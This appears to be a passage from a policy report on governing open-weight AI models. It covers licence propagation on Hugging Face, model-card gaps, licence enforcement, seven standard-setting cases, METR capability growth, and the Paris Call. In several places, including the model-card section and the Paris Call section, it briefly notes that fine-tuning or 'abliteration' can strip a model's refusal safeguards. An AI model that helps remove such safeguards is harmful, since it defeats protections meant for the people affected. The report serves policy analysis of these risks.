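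Other audits suggest that the problem is worse. Xu and colleagues could follow only recorded links, but *modelDNA* (2026) notes that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and that the field naming the parent is optional and unverified. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 91,067 of them (39%), a model or application had a definite licence label even though the licence of something it was built on was unknown.

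### What a platform could require

Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule that Hugging Face could adopt for models without clear licence information. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, every model must also have a declared licence, and the platform treats a model as restricted if none of its ancestors has known terms. The table gives the average horizon, in steps, depending on how many of the models with unclear licences the platform deals with.

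| Share of unclear models covered | Inherit the parent's terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance of licence terms does little until coverage is nearly complete, because many model families have no known terms to inherit. Mandatory declaration works sooner, but partly by assuming terms that developers haven't stated. Labelling a model "restricted" by default makes its record look complete without specifying which uses are forbidden, and the label could be wrong if the developer wanted no restrictions. Xu and colleagues would therefore add technical records that stay with the weights, such as signed licence histories, though they say these tools are at an early stage.

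### What model cards leave out

The licence is only one of the documents that should reach the next user. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026:

| What the model had | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
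| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-related content in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

The third figure is a generous estimate because the team searched for keywords, so a card that only warned of possible harmful output could count. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consisted of such warnings, without saying how anyone had tested the model or what kind of attack defeated its safeguards. This omission matters most for models with open weights, because fine-tuning can remove their safeguards altogether.

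Model cards also rarely disclosed when a developer had trained a model on another model's output, so users cannot tell where its refusal behaviour came from or what flaws it may have picked up. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so user demand does not seem to improve the cards. Safety documentation instead varied by developer, with Meta and Google writing more than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

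The licence for most Qwen models also conflicts with Alibaba's usage policy. These models use Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without limits on use, so someone who follows the licence may break the policy. Alibaba does not mention the policy in Qwen's model cards. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card and a version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached. The modified licence would settle the conflict for Qwen, but it would no longer count as open source under OSI's definition. Some developers who used it could also lose the EU exemption for open models, which depends on the licence.

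### Who could enforce a licence

The licensor, normally the developer who owns the rights to the model, has the clearest right to sue. A person whom a user harasses or defrauds with the model is not a party to the licence and would usually have to rely on other laws. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion. For BLOOM, the licensor is "the participants of BigScience", and it is unclear which of the more than 1,000 volunteers would pay for a lawsuit.

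Courts have enforced open-source software licences. Pistilli and colleagues cite American and German rulings that treated a breach as copyright infringement, while in France the question has arisen of whether to treat it as a breach of contract. Chae and colleagues give two reasons why model licences are harder to enforce. Copyright generally protects human authorship, and a computer produces a model's weights during training, so there may be no copyright to infringe. A contract claim would need evidence that the user had agreed to the terms, and American courts are often sceptical when a website merely links to them. A person who got an altered copy from a third party may never have seen the original terms.

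In 2025 McDuff and colleagues described the lists of forbidden uses in responsible AI licences as untested in court, and no court appears to have ruled on one since. They also found hardly any tools for detecting violations. Developers can sometimes use hidden marks or compare weights to show that a product contains their model, but this does not show whether the model was put to a forbidden use.

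Hosting platforms can make users accept the licence terms before downloading a model, which would at least help prove that the first recipient agreed to them. They can also remove models without going to court. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. The Apache 2.0 licence of the model it was built on forbade no uses, so Hugging Face did not need a breach of licence to act. Platforms do much less about missing or contradictory licences. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the terms of earlier models and warn users about conflicts.

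The RAIL Initiative argues that licence restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because enforcement is always possible. This is plausible for a company with lawyers and a reputation, which might decide against using a model to screen job applicants, but not for a criminal who is already breaking more serious laws.

This difference is the basis for the argument that restrictions push people towards models released with less care. A hospital that complies with the BLOOM licence cannot use the model for medical advice and may choose one with no restrictions, while a fraudster ignores the terms. If the unrestricted model is also less safe, the licence has made things worse. The figures are consistent with this shift: the share of restrictive licences has fallen, and 61.4% of the models that Chae and colleagues studied had permissive ones. But the figures do not show why users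 chose those models, which may have been better.

A permissive licence also doesn't reliably indicate a careless developer. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 but had tested it against deliberate retraining, which hardly any other developer has reported doing. A user who left a restricted model for gpt-oss probably wouldn't be moving to a less careful developer. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing rates of misuse over time between models with stronger and weaker terms and documentation, but nobody appears to have done so. The comparison would test both this argument and the claim of deterrence.

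## What the seven cases share and where they differ

No one can show that the standard reduced harm in any of the seven cases. Only the child-safety principles can be compared with a count of the harm they address. The cases differ much more in who wrote the standard, how often they revised it and whom it binds.

| Case | Who drafted | Who was absent | What it requires | Capability limit | Time between versions | Whom it binds | Evidence of effect |
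|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's guidance | Working group of 15, eight from companies | Hugging Face, Chinese developers | Up to 22 practices, depending on model and release | "Frontier" models should start with restricted or staged release | 13 months from draft to checklists, apparently none since | Nobody | Surveys of disclosure, with no earlier baseline |
| US monitoring plan | NTIA staff, after 332 comments | Outsiders, as authors | Nothing of developers; officials monitor risks | Consider acting if marginal risks substantially outweigh benefits | No second review | Nobody | None; the cycle apparently never ran |
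| EU code | 13 chairs and vice-chairs, with about 1,000 participants | Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not sign | Assess and reduce systemic risk before release | Compute threshold in the Act; release limits set by each developer | No second version | Signatories; the Act binds all providers | None published |
| Chinese frameworks | TC260 with state bodies and companies; separately, Concordia AI and Z.ai | Civil society, in accounts of TC260's drafting | TC260: measures for each type of risk. Z.ai: tests and a risk zone before release | Z.ai: red lines defined by outcomes | TC260: 12 months. Z.ai: first version in November 2026 | Nobody formally | Z.ai's own account of one staged release |
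| AILuminate | Volunteer groups at MLCommons | Hugging Face, leading Chinese developers | Nothing; MLCommons grades chatbots' answers | Most grades are relative to small open models | Under a year to version 1.0, apparently none since | Nobody | Grades, but no measure of harm |
| Safety by Design | Thorn, All Tech Is Human and company representatives | Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and Chinese developers did not sign | Clean training data, assess models before hosting, remove abusive ones | None stated | 20 months to the follow-up protocol | Signatories, without penalties | Blocked requests; the IWF's count of AI-generated imagery still rose |
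| Licences and the open-source definition | BigScience volunteers; OSI's working groups | OSI participants' employers made no commitment | BLOOM: avoid 13 uses and pass on the terms. OSI: release weights, code and data information | None | OSI: none since version 1.0 | People who accept a licence, though no court has tested the forbidden uses | Visible restrictions halve every 1.31 steps of alteration |

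### How much models change between versions

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. The "time horizon" is the human working time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

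If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon grows over m months by a factor of

2^(m ÷ 3.6)

A 12-month revision cycle therefore gives 2^(12 ÷ 3.6), or about 10 times, and a 24-month cycle gives about 100 times. The same formula applies to the actual intervals:

| Interval | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: first to second draft on misuse | 6 | 3 times |
| TC260: one yearly edition to the next | 12 | 10 times |
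| Partnership on AI: draft to checklists | 13 | 12 times |
| EU code: publication to December 2026 | 17 | 26 times |
| Safety by Design: principles to protocol | 20 | 47 times |
| Partnership on AI: checklists to December 2026 | 24 | 100 times |
| AILuminate: version 1.0 to December 2026 | 24 | 100 times |
| OSI definition: version 1.0 to December 2026 | 25 | 120 times |
| NTIA: report to December 2026 | 28 | 220 times |

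The larger factors are probably too high, because they apply today's rate to the past. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks. That is an increase of up to about 27 times in 20 months, whereas the formula gives 47. The comparison is rough, since METR had found its older tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

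The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even so, a doubling time 10% shorter or longer than 3.6 months would put the two-year growth factor at about 170 or 67, respectively. The individual horizons are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models equally cancels out in comparisons between them.

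These figures describe leading models on software tasks and don't measure risk directly. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while agents do worse on messier work. Harm also depends on defences and on who wants to cause it, so a tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times as much harm. Open-weight models trail the leaders by some months. If that lag stays the same, they improve by the same factor over the same interval, only later.

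Not every standard needs to change as models become more capable. OSI's definition contains nothing about capability, so the 120 in its row hardly matters. The Partnership on AI's definition of a frontier model does need to change, and its question about software tools is already out of date.

Most of the long gaps between versions came after publication. The EU's chairs produced three drafts and a final text in eight months. OSI went from draft 0.0.5 to version 1.0 in about nine months, and MLCommons went from version 0.5 to 1.0 within a year. None of the three appears to have issued a new version since. Deadlines probably explain part of this. The EU's drafters had a legal deadline, and the Partnership on AI published its first draft a week before a summit, but neither had a comparable date for a revision. TC260, by contrast, has an annual occasion for revisions in China's cybersecurity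 week.

### Developers who stay out

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but none of them has signed the EU code or the child-safety principles, and MLCommons doesn't list the leading ones as participants. Their absence matters less where others can apply the standard without them. The AI Act covers a company whose weights Europeans can download, whether or not it signed the code, and MLCommons could download an absent developer's model and grade it. Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, helped write its framework with Concordia AI, but no competitor has to follow it.

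Hugging Face's absence from three of the processes may weaken them more than the absence of any single developer would, because a hosting platform can apply a standard to models whose developers did not take part.

### Who can afford to take part

Some of the best evidence on participation comes from JTC21, a formal committee outside the seven cases. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC use this joint committee to write standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 of its members. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Universities and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%.

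The committee does not publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on what people said about themselves online. Its count may miss members who don't mention their role. But the European Commission agreed that industry had a majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In written answers, the European Commission (2025) named trade union and consumer organisations among the participants and said that several EU officials followed the work.

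Money helps companies influence the process. A company with offices in many countries can join several national delegations, and one participant described experts from seven countries who voiced similar views and turned out to share a line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion.

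*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that standards bodies such as ISO and CEN get part of their funding by charging for access to their standards. Universities and civil society can formally participate, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that a lack of resources or awareness limits their participation in practice. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that small firms, Indigenous communities and the countries of the "Global Majority", roughly those outside Europe and North America, remain underrepresented. It recommends dedicated funding and diversity requirements for committees.

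The lighter processes are cheaper to follow, since anyone can read the EU code or OSI's definition for free, but they are not clearly more balanced. Companies supplied eight of the 15 people (53%) in the Partnership on AI's working group, compared with 38% of the identified JTC21 members, excluding consultants. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that industry also significantly shaped the EU code. OSI did more to spread influence by requiring endorsements from six different groups.

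A corporate majority does not prove capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interest. Companies also made up much of the group that wrote the software bill of materials, and the government adopted the result. The risk of capture seems greatest when all the well-funded participants gain from the same weak rule, as companies did in NTIA's facial recognition talks and could with an easy safety benchmark.

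Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw propose dividing standard-setting between standards bodies and the European Commission, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would continue to make products work together and set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over drafting where a provider's interests conflict with those of the people affected, or where the subject attracts serious political disagreement. This division would suit open weights quite well, since industry bodies could agree on how to record a model's ancestry while a public authority ran the process for deciding which models developers must withhold.

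A public authority would also need to be open about its own role. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman began an inquiry into how the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability when it adopts AI standards, and the Commission has replied. Some power would remain outside the reach of even better committees, since Smith and colleagues observe that whoever controls computing resources, platforms and development tools has a large say in what becomes open and on what terms.

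### The open release of frontier models

The hardest decision is whether a developer may publish the weights of a model at or near the frontier, and most of the groups avoided it. The Partnership on AI wrote no guidelines for such releases, NTIA set no threshold, and the EU's drafters left the limit to each developer. Thorn and its signatories named no test result that would keep an image model private. OSI and MLCommons should not be faulted for this, since neither set out to regulate release.

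Concordia AI and Z.ai give the most direct answer, which is to suspend the release of any model in the red zone. Only two organisations wrote that rule, and they did not need agreement from a rival who would lose by it. Larger groups found it easier to agree on documentation and reporting, which were a smaller sacrifice for their members than withholding a product. Seven cases are too few to establish that wide participation makes a text vague, but the facial recognition talks broke down over the same kind of sacrifice.

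### Copied weights and unmeasured effects

Duties apply to people and companies, and someone can easily copy the weights without passing those duties on. The BLOOM licence is the strongest attempt to prevent this, yet most derivatives soon show no trace of such restrictions. The EU rules rarely apply to the person who removes a model's refusals, and an AILuminate grade does not cover the altered model.

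Changes to the model itself carry over to copies more reliably. Filtering training data leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and every copy has the same gaps. Both the child-safety principles and the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai call for filtering. Platforms can also catch some copies after release, as Invoke does with Thorn's list.

Researchers have mostly measured what companies disclose, how models answer test prompts and whether licence terms survive. Even the IWF's counts of abuse imagery do not distinguish between open and closed models. To find out whether a standard works, researchers would need to know which models people used to cause harm before and after developers or platforms adopted it. No group in the seven cases has collected this information.

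### What made some rules bind

Voluntary rules gained force when someone could withhold something companies wanted. Federal purchasing gave the software bill of materials this force, and the AI Act gives it to the EU code. Harmonised standards put even more pressure on companies because following them brings a presumption of compliance, which Yeung and Shaw consider impractical for most firms to ignore.

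Hosting platforms and payment companies acted faster, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan and a card processor did with Civitai, but they relied on their own judgement. Governments backed texts that many parties had helped to write. A platform could combine both approaches by making a shared standard a condition of hosting. Civitai's promise to assess models before hosting them came close to this, but nobody penalised it when it failed to do so. None of these pressures affects someone who already has the model weights and needs no contract, platform or payment service.

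### The Paris Call

Governments and companies made a new voluntary pledge at a meeting of about 50 people that President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) declares that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, responsibility for each actor according to its role, and a system for sharing warnings about serious incidents.

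The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's news report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives six countries and ten companies, so the list may have changed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes any of the eleven companies at the top of the open-weight ranking. Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, which had not joined the child-safety principles, signed the declaration, but it sets no specific duties for hosting platforms.

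The wording is weakest on open weights. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, but they only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove the safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The text mentions one way to remove them, "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes copies that others have downloaded.

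Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French non-profit that works to prevent major AI risks, said the Call lacked teeth. The criticism is largely right, because the text has no penalties, deadlines or shared limit on risk. Its signatories do promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which could matter where such standards exist. But in France, Finland and the Netherlands, the AI Act already binds developers without the pledge.

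Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The Paris signatories cite that call, but the developers among them promise only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The softer wording is unsurprising, since companies signed the Paris text but not the governments' call. CeSIA wants something firmer than either text. In a press release for an earlier appeal, CeSIA (2025) argued that only an international agreement could ensure that companies develop AI safely.

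### Limits in relative terms

Although these standards are flexible, five of the seven cases set a limit in relative or qualitative terms. The Partnership on AI asks whether a model is "significantly" more capable than the state of the art, and NTIA wanted officials to ask whether risks substantially outweigh benefits. Signatories of the EU code judge whether a risk is "acceptable". Concordia AI and Z.ai set red lines for outcomes, and MLCommons grades most chatbots against small open models.

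Relative limits change without a vote, and they can move in opposite directions. Progress in closed models loosens the Partnership on AI's limit, while progress in small open models should tighten MLCommons' grades. Concordia AI and Z.ai's limit changes with the state of defences.

A limit stated in words rather than numbers also leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it, often the developer that wants to publish a model. AILuminate is the only one of the five whose drafters set numerical limits themselves. Those limits are based on how often a chatbot answers harmful prompts with its original safeguards in place.
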